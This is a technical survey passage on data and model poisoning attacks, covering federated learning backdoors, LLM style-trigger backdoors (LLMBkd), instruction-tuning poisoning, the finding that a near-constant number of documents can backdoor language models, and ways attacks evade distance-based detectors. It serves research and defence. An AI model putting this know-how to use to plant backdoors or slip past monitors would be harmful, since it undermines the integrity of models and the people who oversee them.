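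The generator $G$ learns to make the model assign the attacker's label. The second part of the perturbation pushes each pixel in the direction that most raises the loss on the correct label $y$. With $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ both at 4/255, no pixel changes by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Malicious clients also train their local models on triggered images, as in other backdoor attacks.

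The attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients, and the server selected 10 of the 100 in each of 1,000 rounds. Each client's data had its own mix of classes. The table gives averages over the clients' personalised models, and its last column gives the highest success rate among six older attacks.

| Dataset | Method | Main-task accuracy | Bad-PFL's success rate | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
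| CIFAR-10 | FedBN | 80.72% | 82.22% | 59.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedRep | 80.29% | 97.95% | 28.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedBN | 51.96% | 93.96% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedRep | 48.49% | 94.80% | 24.04% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | FedBN | 94.20% | 99.52% | 48.82% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | FedRep | 93.77% | 97.39% | 25.20% |

Accuracy was similar under all the attacks, but Fan and colleagues don't report it for the same federation without an attacker, so the effect on the main task is unclear. The attack adds little work for a malicious client, whose local training under FedRep took 1.21 seconds instead of 0.45.

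Fan and colleagues measured durability by letting clients fine-tune their finished models on clean data. After 45 steps, about three passes over a client's data, the attack's success rate under FedRep fell from 97.95% to 97.01%. Neurotoxin's rate under FedBN fell from 59.48% to 18.35% in the same test. The malicious clients took part until training ended, so Fan and colleagues were asking a different question from Nguyen and colleagues.

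#### How much of the attack is poisoning

Fan and colleagues write that a model trained on natural data "inevitably embeds the backdoor". If so, much of Bad-PFL amounts to using a generator to make adversarial examples. The attack's success rate was as high as 94.01% when only one of the 100 clients was malicious. Fan and colleagues varied the share of triggered samples in the malicious clients' training from 10% to 50%, but did not report the obvious control of 0%.

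Their experiments show that the generated part is essential. The success rate dropped to 13.74% under FedBN and 12.82% under FedRep without it, but was still 68.56% and 79.32% without the noise against the true class.

To test whether the generator had learned real features of the target class, Fan and colleagues trained a new model on CIFAR-10 with the noise added to every training image of that class. The model recognised only 6.70% of clean test images of the class, compared with 80.30% after normal training. Adding the generated features as well raised this to 39.10%. The model may have learned something about the class from the features, as the researchers conclude, but the features may also have cancelled some of the noise. In a separate measurement, the noise and the features changed a pixel in the same direction only 26.28% of the time.

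Excluding every malicious client early enough removes a planted backdoor, but it leaves the model just as sensitive to the natural features of an aeroplane. Training the model to resist small perturbations would be a more promising remedy for that part of the attack.

Comparisons between these attacks depend on who runs them. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) introduced PFedBA, which optimises the trigger and the poisoned model together, and reported that it worked against ten personalised methods and got past the leading defences. When Fan and colleagues tested PFedBA under FedRep with three defences, it succeeded on 32% to 56% of images. In the same tests, IBA succeeded on 49% to 79%, and Bad-PFL on 89% to 92%.

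### Writing style as a trigger

A generator can brighten a pixel by 2%, but it can't change a word by 2%. Early backdoors for text therefore inserted an odd word or a fixed sentence, which often made the text ungrammatical. Later ones used sentence structure or style. You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, had a language model do the rewriting. Their attack, LLMBkd, is clean-label and works in these steps:

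1. The attacker chooses a style, such as Biblical English, and a target label, such as "positive".
2. A language model rewrites ordinary texts in that style and makes their content fit the label. A rewritten film review really is favourable.
3. The attacker adds the rewritten texts to the training data. The classifier learns that Biblical English means "positive".
4. After training, the attacker has the language model rewrite an unfavourable review in the same style, and the classifier labels it positive.

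You et al. used two versions of GPT-3.5 to attack RoBERTa, a text classifier, on four English datasets covering film reviews, abusive language and news topics. On the film reviews, the classifier was 93.0% accurate without poison. The table gives attack success rates when the poison equalled 1% of the 6,920 training reviews, or about 69 texts.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
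| BadNets | A rare word | 6.9% |
| Addsent | An inserted sentence | 19.2% |
| SynBkd | A sentence structure | 26.6% |
| StyleBkd | Tweets | 11.7% |
| StyleBkd | Biblical English | 19.1% |
| LLMBkd | Tweets | 26.1% |
| LLMBkd | Biblical English | 92.0% |

StyleBkd uses a smaller model that the attacker must first train on examples of each style. It did far worse than LLMBkd with the same Biblical style, so the quality of the rewriting matters. The choice of style matters about as much. A classifier learns a style as a shortcut only if the style differs enough from the clean training texts, so tweet style is a weak trigger for casual film reviews, which already resemble tweets. An attacker who wants a strong trigger therefore has to use a style that a human moderator might also notice.

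The reviews in this dataset have lower-case names and stray spaces. You et al. gave the rewritten texts the same formatting, because the classifier could otherwise have learned to detect tidy punctuation instead of style. On all four datasets, LLMBkd at a 1% poisoning rate matched or beat the older attacks at 5%.

An attacker who knows what type of model the victim uses can also choose the most useful texts. The attacker trains a clean classifier of that type and keeps the rewritten texts that the classifier rates least likely to have the target label. If the classifier gives a text a 99% probability of being positive, the training signal is proportional to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing from it. At 20%, the signal is 0.8, or 80 times stronger, and the model can easily reduce its error by linking the style to the positive label. This selection made every attack in the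 comparison stronger. But it may also favour texts that the language model failed to make positive, which would make the attack closer to ordinary label flipping.

### Poisoned instructions

Chat assistants learn to follow requests through instruction tuning, in which a model trains on a fairly small set of requests paired with good answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that an attacker can exploit this efficiency, changing the model's behaviour by corrupting a few pairs. Its attack, AutoPoison, uses a second language model to answer harmless requests in the way the attacker wants, such as by including particular content. Each poisoned pair consists of an ordinary request and a fluent, slightly skewed reply.

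AutoPoison needs no trigger because its bias appears in answers to ordinary requests. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) uses a task instruction as the trigger and leaves the input text unchanged. ChatGPT infers a plausible instruction from a few examples with wrong labels, and the poisoned model learns to give the attacker's label whenever that instruction accompanies the input. Because the trigger isn't tied to any particular text, it can transfer to other tasks. Zhao and colleagues write that such backdoors persisted across several language tasks and resisted attempts to remove them.

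Accounts are less consistent on how few samples an attacker needs. Zhao et al. cite a 2023 attack by Wan et al. in which 100 poisoned samples were enough to embed hidden triggers. You et al. describe the same work as degrading instruction-tuned models "with limited effectiveness". Both can be true, since planting a trigger is a narrower aim than degrading a model overall.

In federated instruction tuning, several organisations, called clients, tune one language model without sharing their data. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) shows that malicious clients can undo the model's safety training by replacing their data with examples of unsafe behaviour, which software can generate without human effort. These clients otherwise train normally. The server has difficulty telling their models from those of honest clients, perhaps because both groups teach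 the model to answer requests fluently and differ only in which requests it should refuse.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* proposes a defence that repairs the model after federated training, without trying to identify the attackers. The server has the language model generate examples of safe behaviour, then fine-tunes the model on them. The paper reports that this repairs the damage. A hidden trigger would be a harder test of the defence, because the server's examples would be unlikely to contain it.

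All these attacks on text date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer models write more convincingly, which should help with the rewriting, but the old success rates are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could poison a current model.

### A near-constant number of documents

The size of the victim model and its training set may matter less to a poisoning attack than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of the computing budget, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that a backdoor needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents at every size, whereas earlier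 studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

The same number of poisoned documents makes up about one forty-third as large a share of the largest dataset as of the smallest. A plausible reason the attack still works is that clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses, the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents, however much other text it trains on. By contrast, every clean sample counteracts an attack on overall accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues had expected this difference when their own attack weakened on larger image datasets.

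The finding makes language-model backdoors look more feasible, but it also weakens one reason for using a generator, which is speed. If the number of documents stays small, an attacker could write them by hand. A generator could still be useful for adding variety, because companies commonly remove near-duplicates from training text, and a language model can express the same poison in many ways.

The number of poisoned examples needed may not stay constant for a trigger like LLMBkd's. Film reviews contain almost no Biblical English, but a large collection of web text contains a great deal of it, including the Bible. That clean text would teach the model how to treat the style, so the attacker might need more poison as the collection grew. The number could well stay constant on a narrow task such as classifying news. The 1% poisoning rate used by You and colleagues amounts to 69 film reviews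 but 1,080 news articles. If 69 were enough for both, the attacker would need to poison only 0.06% of the news dataset.

A fixed number of documents does not translate directly to federated learning, where averaging dilutes what a malicious client's model has learned. An attack there also depends on the share of clients the attacker controls and how often the server selects them, neither of which Souly and colleagues varied in their experiments.

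## Attacks that generate the model update itself

Since a federated server receives only model updates, an attacker who controls a client's software can build a harmful update directly instead of poisoning training samples. Two groups of attacks use generative models for this and need no real training data. In one, a graph autoencoder recombines other clients' models into a malicious one. In the other, a generator uses the global model to make artificial images, and the malicious client trains on them.

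### Building a malicious model from honest ones

Kai Li and several co-authors have published at least four versions of the graph-autoencoder attack. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, describe a malicious device on a wireless network that has no training data but overhears the models that honest devices upload. If $w_a$ is the malicious model, $w_g$ the global model after averaging and $F$ the training loss over all clients' data, the attacker's problem is

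$$\max_{w_a} F(w_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w_a - w_g\| \le d_T.$$

The attacker wants the highest possible loss, but the malicious model must stay within a distance $d_T$ of the global model so that the server doesn't reject it as an outlier.

The server weights each model by the amount of data its sender claims to have, and this attacker can claim any plausible amount. Suppose five honest devices have 1,000 samples each. If the attacker also claims 1,000, its model gets a sixth of the total weight, and the distance limit lets it shift the average by at most a fifth of $d_T$ per round. If it claims 5,000, it can shift the average by up to $d_T$ per round.

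The method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{w_a} F(w_g) - \lambda\,(\|w_a - w_g\| - d_T).$$

It then alternates between two steps. First, the autoencoder produces a malicious model with $\lambda$ fixed. Next, the program should raise $\lambda$ if that model exceeded the distance limit and lower it if the model was within the limit. The printed update rule has the wrong sign and does the opposite.

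To produce the malicious model, the attacker goes through four steps:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between every pair of overheard models. The resulting table defines a graph in which each model is a point.
2. The encoder compresses the graph, and the decoder rebuilds an altered table of similarities.
3. The attacker uses the original table to split the honest models into patterns across devices and the strength of each pattern in each weight.
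4. It combines the original strengths with the patterns of the altered table. This gives a new set of models, and the attacker uploads one of them.

If the rows of $W$ are the honest models, and $B$ and $\hat B$ hold the patterns of the original and altered tables, the new models are

$$\hat W = \hat B B^{-1} W.$$

This formula restricts the attack severely. Both pattern matrices are orthogonal, so each new model is a weighted mix of honest ones, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the patterns are derived from a graph in the standard way, and the two sets match in order and signs, the weights also add up to 1. One such mix is $\tfrac{2}{3}w_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}w_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}w_3$. It keeps everything the honest models have in common. If they scatter independently around a common centre, it also lies about as far from that centre as they do.

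Much of the stealth may therefore come from the formula rather than from anything the autoencoder learns. The same property makes serious damage hard to explain. An obvious control would be random mixes that follow the same rules, but the paper doesn't include it. It also doesn't explain how an attacker without data can calculate $F$.

*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds the graph from individual weights instead of whole models. Two weights have a strong link if they vary together across devices. The encoder is variational, so it gives each point's code a mean and a spread. The attacker also selects which overheard models to use. The experiments use 100 to 300 weights, so the table of links between them has at most 90,000 entries. Like the Hessian, this table would be far too large for a network with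 millions of weights.

According to the 2024 paper, this version still works, though less well, if the attacker overhears only one model. But with one model, the graph records only whether two weights have the same sign, because the cosine similarity of two single numbers is always 1 or −1.

### Accuracy and distance

The attack in the main 2023 paper targets support vector machines, which have far fewer weights than a modern neural network. The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5 to 25 honest devices and usually one or two attackers. Without an attack, accuracy rose to 96%. Under attack, the global model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10.

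The 96% is unlikely to apply to CIFAR-10, where linear classifiers usually reach only about 40% on all ten classes. It is also unclear how many classes the victims had to distinguish. In one example, the classifier misclassifies three 0s as 6s and five 6s as 0s, and its accuracy of 73.3% matches eight errors in 30 images. The published loss function is also for two classes, where random guessing would score 50%.

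*Exploring Adversarial Graph Autoencoders to Manipulate Federated Learning*, an earlier conference version by Li, Yuan and colleagues, reports that the global model's training accuracy on MNIST reached 99.6% without an attack and fluctuated between 7.5% and 89.2% with one. The paper also compares average accuracy and detection rates under this attack with those under a backdoor attack.

| Devices | Accuracy, graph attack | Accuracy, backdoor | Detected, graph attack | Detected, backdoor |
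|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.8% | 92.3% | 0.8% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 94.7% | 0.7% | 38.3% |
| 15 | 81.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% | 48.6% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 75.9% |
| 25 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 1.5% | 96.3% |

A backdoor attack is a poor baseline here because it is meant to preserve accuracy. With 25 devices, accuracy under the backdoor attack was slightly higher than the 99.6% reported without an attack. The paper also doesn't state the threshold used for the detection rates.

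*Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a version for networks of small sensors, with two attackers and five honest devices. The local models' accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. Without an attack-free baseline, these figures don't show how much the attack reduced accuracy.

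The main evidence that these attacks are stealthy is that the malicious models lie close to the global model. In the main 2023 paper, they were closer than the honest models on all three datasets. Li and colleagues found the same in 2025 with three attackers and five honest devices, while an older model-poisoning attack produced models much farther away. An ordinary variational autoencoder also produced conspicuous models in the 2023 tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder ignoring the graph, but it may also be because the autoencoder isn't restricted to mixing honest models.

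The 2023 abstract claims that existing defences fail to detect the attack, but the experiments only compare distances. They don't run Krum, the aggregation rule the paper names as an example of what the attack should evade. A server might also be able to detect the attacker by checking for a client whose model is always the closest to the average.

The paper's convergence theorem adds little support. It gives an upper limit on how much worse the global model can become, so it can't establish that the attack does substantial harm. The proof also uses Jensen's inequality backwards, assuming that the mean of the squares is at most the square of the mean. For the values 0 and 2, the mean of the squares is 2, but the square of the mean is 1.

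### What a distance limit leaves open

Li and colleagues chose Euclidean distance as their test because, they say, it captures both the size and the direction of a model. But two updates can be equally far from the average and point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and two honest clients send the updates (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.2). These move the first weight in opposite directions and the second in the same direction. If an attacker sends (0, −0.3), that update is closer to the honest average of (0, 0.2) than either honest update is, even though it moves the second weight the opposite way.

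The average of all three updates is about (0, 0.03). The malicious update is 0.33 away from it and the honest updates are each 0.62 away, so a distance check would rank the attacker as the least suspicious client. Without the attacker, the average would have been (0, 0.2), so the attack removed five sixths of that round's progress. Comparing directions would show that the malicious update points exactly opposite to the honest average.

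The attacker can hide here only because the honest clients' updates differ so much. If the honest clients had sent (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2), each of their updates would be 0.19 from the new average, and the attacker's would stand out at a distance of 0.33. Non-IID data therefore helps this kind of attack by making honest updates differ more.

An update of ordinary length can still have its changes spread across the weights in an unusual way. Changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each gives a length of 1, and so does changing 100 weights by 0.1 each, but a server that examines individual weights could tell the two updates apart. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an attack that alters only a small fraction of the update to remain inconspicuous.

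### Overhearing other clients

The graph attack works only if the attacker can read the honest devices' models. In the 2023 tests, average accuracy fell by 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset, as the number of overheard devices rose from 3 to 25. Li and colleagues point out that anyone within range can receive a radio signal, and they cite work in which attackers deciphered encrypted data from limited initial information. The 2024 paper adds that quantum computers could make such deciphering easier.

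These are weak grounds for assuming that the attacker has access. Encryption between clients and the server is routine, and an attacker who could break it could attack more valuable systems than a digit classifier. Secure aggregation would also keep the attacker from getting its input, but it would stop the server from checking distances.

The attack also has a timing problem, because the malicious device must wait for the honest uploads, train its autoencoder on them and send its own model before the server closes the round.

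An attacker who controls several clients could train some of them honestly and use the resulting updates as stand-ins for other clients' updates. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, an older attack, Little is Enough, starts this way. This method requires real data, which the graph attack was designed to avoid needing.

### Images made from the global model

*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has no data and can't read anyone else's updates. They assume that connections are encrypted and that anyone can join the federation, so the attacker registers fake clients. Their example is a rare-disease study with anonymous participants, where an outsider would struggle to obtain data or find real participants to compromise.

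The simplest attack in this situation is to send random weights, but it rarely works. Only 2.62% of such updates on Fashion-MNIST and 6.57% on CIFAR-10 got past multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. Huang and colleagues therefore use the global model to create images, give them an arbitrary label and train on them. They propose two ways to make the images.

DFA-R passes a random image through a small filter layer. It adjusts the filter until the global model is as unsure as possible about the result, with a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes. DFA-G trains a generator $G_\theta$ against one fixed label $\tilde y$:

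$$\max_\theta\; -\log f_{\tilde y}(G_\theta(z)),$$

where $f_{\tilde y}$ is the probability the global model gives to that label and $z$ is random noise. If the label is 7, the generator learns to make images that the global model is sure are not 7s. The malicious client then trains its model to call them 7s. PoisonGAN's generator has to imitate a real class, whereas these images need not look like anything, since nobody sees them.

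While training the malicious model $w$, the client adds a penalty for distance to its loss:

$$\|w - w(t)\| - \|w(t) - w(t-1)\|,$$

where $w(t)$ and $w(t-1)$ are the two latest global models. Huang and colleagues intend this to make the malicious change about as large as the global model's last one. But the second term doesn't depend on $w$, so it has no effect on training. The penalty simply pulls the malicious model towards the current global one.

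#### Damage under four defences

The attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients, and the server sampled 10 clients per round. The data were moderately non-IID. The table shows the global model's highest accuracy in each run, in percent. Min-Max is an older attack that shifts the average of the honest updates as far as it can without exceeding the distances between them. In these tests, it had access to those updates.

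| Dataset (accuracy without attack or defence) | Defence | Min-Max | DFA-R | DFA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (82) | Multi-Krum | 67.3 | 52.6 | 64.3 |
| | Bulyan | 56.8 | 70.8 | 59.8 |
| | Trimmed mean | 37.8 | 21.9 | 51.3 |
| | Median | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50) | Multi-Krum | 27.8 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| | Bulyan | 21.2 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12.6 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| | Median | 24.9 | 24.7 | 23.8 |
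| SVHN (86) | Multi-Krum | 28.0 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| | Bulyan | 19.7 | 19.3 | 42.7 |
| | Trimmed mean | 42.5 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| | Median | 43.4 | 68.1 | 65.1 |

DFA-G did more damage than Min-Max in 7 of the 12 cases, although it used far less information. Each DFA variant at least halved accuracy in 7 cases. Neither variant is consistently better, and an attacker who doesn't know the defence can't tell which to use.

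Some of the accuracy loss that Huang and colleagues report comes from the defences. They measure every loss against a federation with no defence, yet they acknowledge that the median rule has low accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 data even without an attack. They also call the relative loss of accuracy the "attack success rate", so their figures aren't comparable with success rates for backdoors or targeted attacks. Each client had about 50 CIFAR-10 images, and the model classified only half of the test images correctly before any attack.

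Unlike most papers on generative poisoning, this one tests whether training the generator matters. On CIFAR-10, training the DFA-R filter changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point under any of the four defences. On Fashion-MNIST under the trimmed mean, however, training it lowered accuracy from about 51% to 21.9%. DFA-G benefited from training more consistently.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the generated images with real ones carrying the same arbitrary label, and the attack did less damage. This is a stronger reason to use a generator than in PoisonGAN, where the generator only makes up for a lack of real data.

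The method does share PoisonGAN's dependence on a good global model, and the attack is relatively weak in the first rounds.

#### A backdoor without task data

*DarkFed* (2024) extends the idea to backdoors and claims to be the first data-free backdoor attack on federated learning. "Data-free" here means the attacker needs no data related to the main task, so the attack also suits fake clients. The paper reports performance comparable to leading attacks that use such data.

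Planting a backdoor this way is harder than causing general damage, because the malicious client has to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary images. It has none of those images, so it can't measure that accuracy directly.

### Control of the data or of the software

Data poisoning requires the least access. An ordinary phone user can take photographs and label them wrongly without touching the training software. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* notes that label flipping requires no knowledge of the underlying model. To send an arbitrary update, an attacker must alter the client software or write a replacement that the server accepts.

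| | VagueGAN | DFA | Graph autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data needed | The client's own | None | None |
| What the attacker reads | The client's data | The global model | The global model and other clients' current models |
| What the attacker changes | Training samples | Training samples and loss function | The uploaded model |
| Does encrypting the connection stop it? | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker breaks the encryption |

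DFA-G is close to a data-poisoning attack. Without the distance penalty, its malicious clients would train normally on generated images. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the penalty weakened the attack by only about half a point of accuracy under multi-Krum and by less than five points under the other defences. An attacker who could read the global model and replace the local images might therefore do most of the damage without changing the client's software.

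Whether data or control of the client software is harder to get depends on the federation. If anyone can join, the attacker controls the software on its own clients, so suitable data may be harder to get. In a closed group of hospitals or factories, a malicious member already has real data and has little use for a data-free attack. An outsider who breaks into one member's image archive can poison the data but may have no access to the training program.

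An attacker also needs many fake clients. Huang and colleagues tested attacks in which 10% to 30% of clients were fake, and cite earlier work that found smaller shares ineffective. To make up 20% of a federation with a million honest phones, the attacker would have to register 250,000 fake ones.

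## How damage and stealth are measured, and how large the effects are

Papers on generative poisoning often report damage in ways that aren't directly comparable. The 2017 autoencoder paper gives the lowest accuracy its victim reached, while Huang and colleagues give the highest accuracy in each run. Measures of stealth vary even more, and two recent ones can give good scores to an attack that is easy to detect or a detector that does nothing. But Sun and colleagues tested seven attacks on the same simulated federation, which allows a rough estimate of how much a generator adds to an attack.

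### Measures of damage

For an untargeted attack, the usual measure is the drop in main-task accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, define it as

$$I = A - A^{*},$$

where $A$ is the highest accuracy the global model reaches in any round without an attack, and $A^{*}$ is the highest it reaches under attack. Suppose a clean run peaks at 82%. In the attacked run, accuracy climbs to 80%, then the attack ruins the model and accuracy stays at 10% until training ends. The measured drop is 2 points. This is fair to an operator who saves every version and releases the best one, but an operator who releases the last version loses 72 points.

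When accuracy starts high, a drop of a few points can mean a large relative increase in errors. With 30% malicious clients, PCDM lowered accuracy on MNIST by only 1.6 points, from 98.7% to 97.1%, but this more than doubled the share of misread digits, from 1.3% to 2.9%.

Overall accuracy hides most of the damage from a targeted attack, so researchers report the error on the affected class or the attack success rate, which Liu and colleagues define as

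$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{s \to t}}{N_s},$$

where $N_s$ is the number of test images in the source class and $N_{s \to t}$ is the number of those that the model assigns to the target class.

*Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, instead divides by the number of images the model classifies correctly. If a clean model gets 90 of 100 source images right and the poisoned model assigns 63 of the 100 to the target class, the success rate is 63% of all source images but 70% of the correctly classified ones. Either figure should also be compared with the clean model's rate, which Muñoz-González and colleagues reported for pGAN, because an ordinary classifier already makes some of the errors the attacker wants.

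When the target is a single image, each run of the attack either succeeds or fails, so the precision of the estimated success rate depends on the number of runs. Yang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a different image in each of ten runs and succeeded every time. That result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%.

### Stealth of a sample

For an attack that alters real images, two measures compare each altered image with its original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the pixels. For brightness levels from 0 to 255,

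$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a fainter change. Changing every pixel by 16 levels gives 24 dB, and changing every pixel by one level gives 48 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. For patches $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the usual formula is

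$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. Take a patch with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. Brightening every pixel by 16 levels gives an SSIM of about 0.99. Raising a random half of the pixels by 16 and lowering the others by 16 gives about 0.50. PSNR is 24 dB in both cases, although the first patch only looks a little lighter and the second looks grainy.

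Published values need checking. Yang, Zheng and colleagues report an average PSNR above 60 dB and an average SSIM of about 0.93 for their attack, which uses gradient matching without a generator. These figures are inconsistent, because at 60 dB the typical change is a quarter of one brightness level, which would normally leave SSIM above 0.99. That change would also be surprisingly small for an attack with a perturbation limit of 16. Their results table lists different values for poisoned images, a PSNR of 0.7 and an SSIM of 0.6. If that PSNR is in decibels, the typical pixel differs from the original by about 235 of the 255 levels.

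Neither measure works for images that a generator makes from random noise, as in pGAN, PoisonGAN and PoiCGAN, because there is no original to compare them with. Researchers can instead run an outlier filter and compare the shares of poisoned and genuine samples it rejects. A filter that removes 20% of each does no better than removing samples at random. In the pGAN experiments, the filter removed a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones.

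Sample-level stealth matters only if someone can inspect the samples. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the clients are phones, because the data never leave the device, and they consider clean-label poisoning irrelevant in that setting. A hospital or bank can inspect the records it collects from its own patients or customers before training, so a realistic image may help an attacker there.

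### Stealth of an update

A federated server can compare updates by the distance between them or by the cosine of the angle between them. When models have millions of weights, researchers often simplify the comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the models differ most. They can then plot each model as a point using the first two directions.

In the PCA plots by Sun and colleagues, models poisoned by label flipping lie away from the honest ones. VagueGAN's models lie among the honest ones but cover a much smaller area, while PCDM's are spread about as widely as the honest models. The plots support the claim that PCDM avoids VagueGAN's uniformity, but two dimensions can hide a difference that a detector could use. Suppose honest models vary a lot in two weights and hardly at all in a third, and poisoning always raises the third weight by a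 small amount. PCA leaves the third weight out of the plot because it contributes little to the total variation, so the two groups overlap even though checking that weight would separate them.

Sun and colleagues also argue that PCDM's updates don't differ significantly from honest ones in distance, direction or distribution, because the updates got past defences that examine these properties. They report no significance test, and an update that passes a filter may still differ from honest ones by less than the filter's threshold.

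#### The Model Indistinguishability Score

Liu and colleagues reduce the PCA plot to one number. If $u$ is the centre of the honest models and $u^{\text{poi}}$ the centre of the poisoned ones, their Model Indistinguishability Score is

$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{\lVert u - u^{\text{poi}} \rVert}.$$

A higher score is meant to indicate better concealment. On the power-line images, PoiCGAN scored 375 and the three baseline attacks scored between 58 and 67. These scores correspond to a distance of about 0.0027 between PoiCGAN's centre and the honest one, roughly six times closer than the baselines' centres, which were 0.015 to 0.017 away.

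The score depends on the scale of the network's weights. If every weight were ten times larger, the distance would be ten times larger and the score ten times smaller, but the poisoned models would be just as easy to pick out. Scores from different networks therefore can't be compared. Sun and colleagues, who use a different distance measure after PCA, consider an attack covert enough to evade most detectors if the distance stays below about 15. That is nearly a thousand times the distance at which Liu and colleagues consider the baselines conspicuous.

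The score also does not depend on how widely the models scatter around their centres. It is 375 whether both groups scatter by 0.0001, in which case a gap of 0.0027 separates them completely, or by 0.01, in which case they overlap almost entirely.

The score can even be high for attacks that are easy to detect. Suppose half of the malicious models lie far to the left of the honest ones and half lie equally far to the right. The two groups have the same centre, so the score is infinite, although every malicious model is an obvious outlier. A tight cluster of near-identical malicious models in the middle of the honest group would also score very high, and this pattern is what makes VagueGAN detectable. Dividing the distance by the scatter within each group would solve the problem of scale and part of the problem of spread. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to separate the two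 groups and measure its accuracy on models it hasn't seen.

### Scores for a detector

A third way to measure stealth is to run a detector and count its mistakes. Recall is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags by mistake. Sun and colleagues combine them into a composite score:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \big(0.6 \times \text{recall} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})\big).$$

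They give recall more weight because they consider missing an attacker more harmful than temporarily excluding an honest client. But a detector that flags everyone has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, which gives it 60 points. One that flags no one gets 40, and one that flags each client by coin toss gets 50 on average. A detector can even score 55 without examining any updates, so that score isn't evidence of partial success. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall avoids this problem, because every detector that ignores the updates then scores zero on average.

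The composite also does not reflect how rare attackers are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious clients and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, for a score of 84. With 30 malicious clients among 100, it flags 24 attackers and 7 honest clients. With 10 malicious clients among 10,000, it flags 8 attackers and 999 honest clients. The score is 84 in both cases, but precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, falls from 77% to under 1%. Sun and colleagues also report precision, which is more useful than the composite for a large federation.

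### Seven attacks on one federation

The comparison by Sun and colleagues used 100 clients, and the server drew 20 of them in each of 200 rounds. Every attack ran with the same random seeds and the same division of data among the clients. The table shows the global model's accuracy in percent under FedAvg with IID data. The percentages in the headings are the share of clients that were malicious, and "heavy noise" means the malicious clients added strong random noise to their real images.

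| Attack | MNIST, 30% | Fashion-MNIST, 30% | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-10, 30% | CIFAR-100, 5% | CIFAR-100, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 88.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Heavy noise | 98.1 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 48.6 |
| Label flipping | 98.1 | 85.5 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 53.0 | 46.7 |
| PoisonGAN | 98.0 | 85.1 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| VagueGAN | 97.5 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 71.9 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
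| PCDM | 97.1 | 84.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 52.1 | 37.3 |

On CIFAR-10, malicious clients lowered accuracy by only 3.2 to 4.6 points, even when they made up 30% of all clients. The best generative attack lowered it by 1.2 points more than label flipping, which needs no generator. With non-IID data, label flipping lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 68.8% and PCDM lowered it to 66.3%, a gap of 2.5 points.

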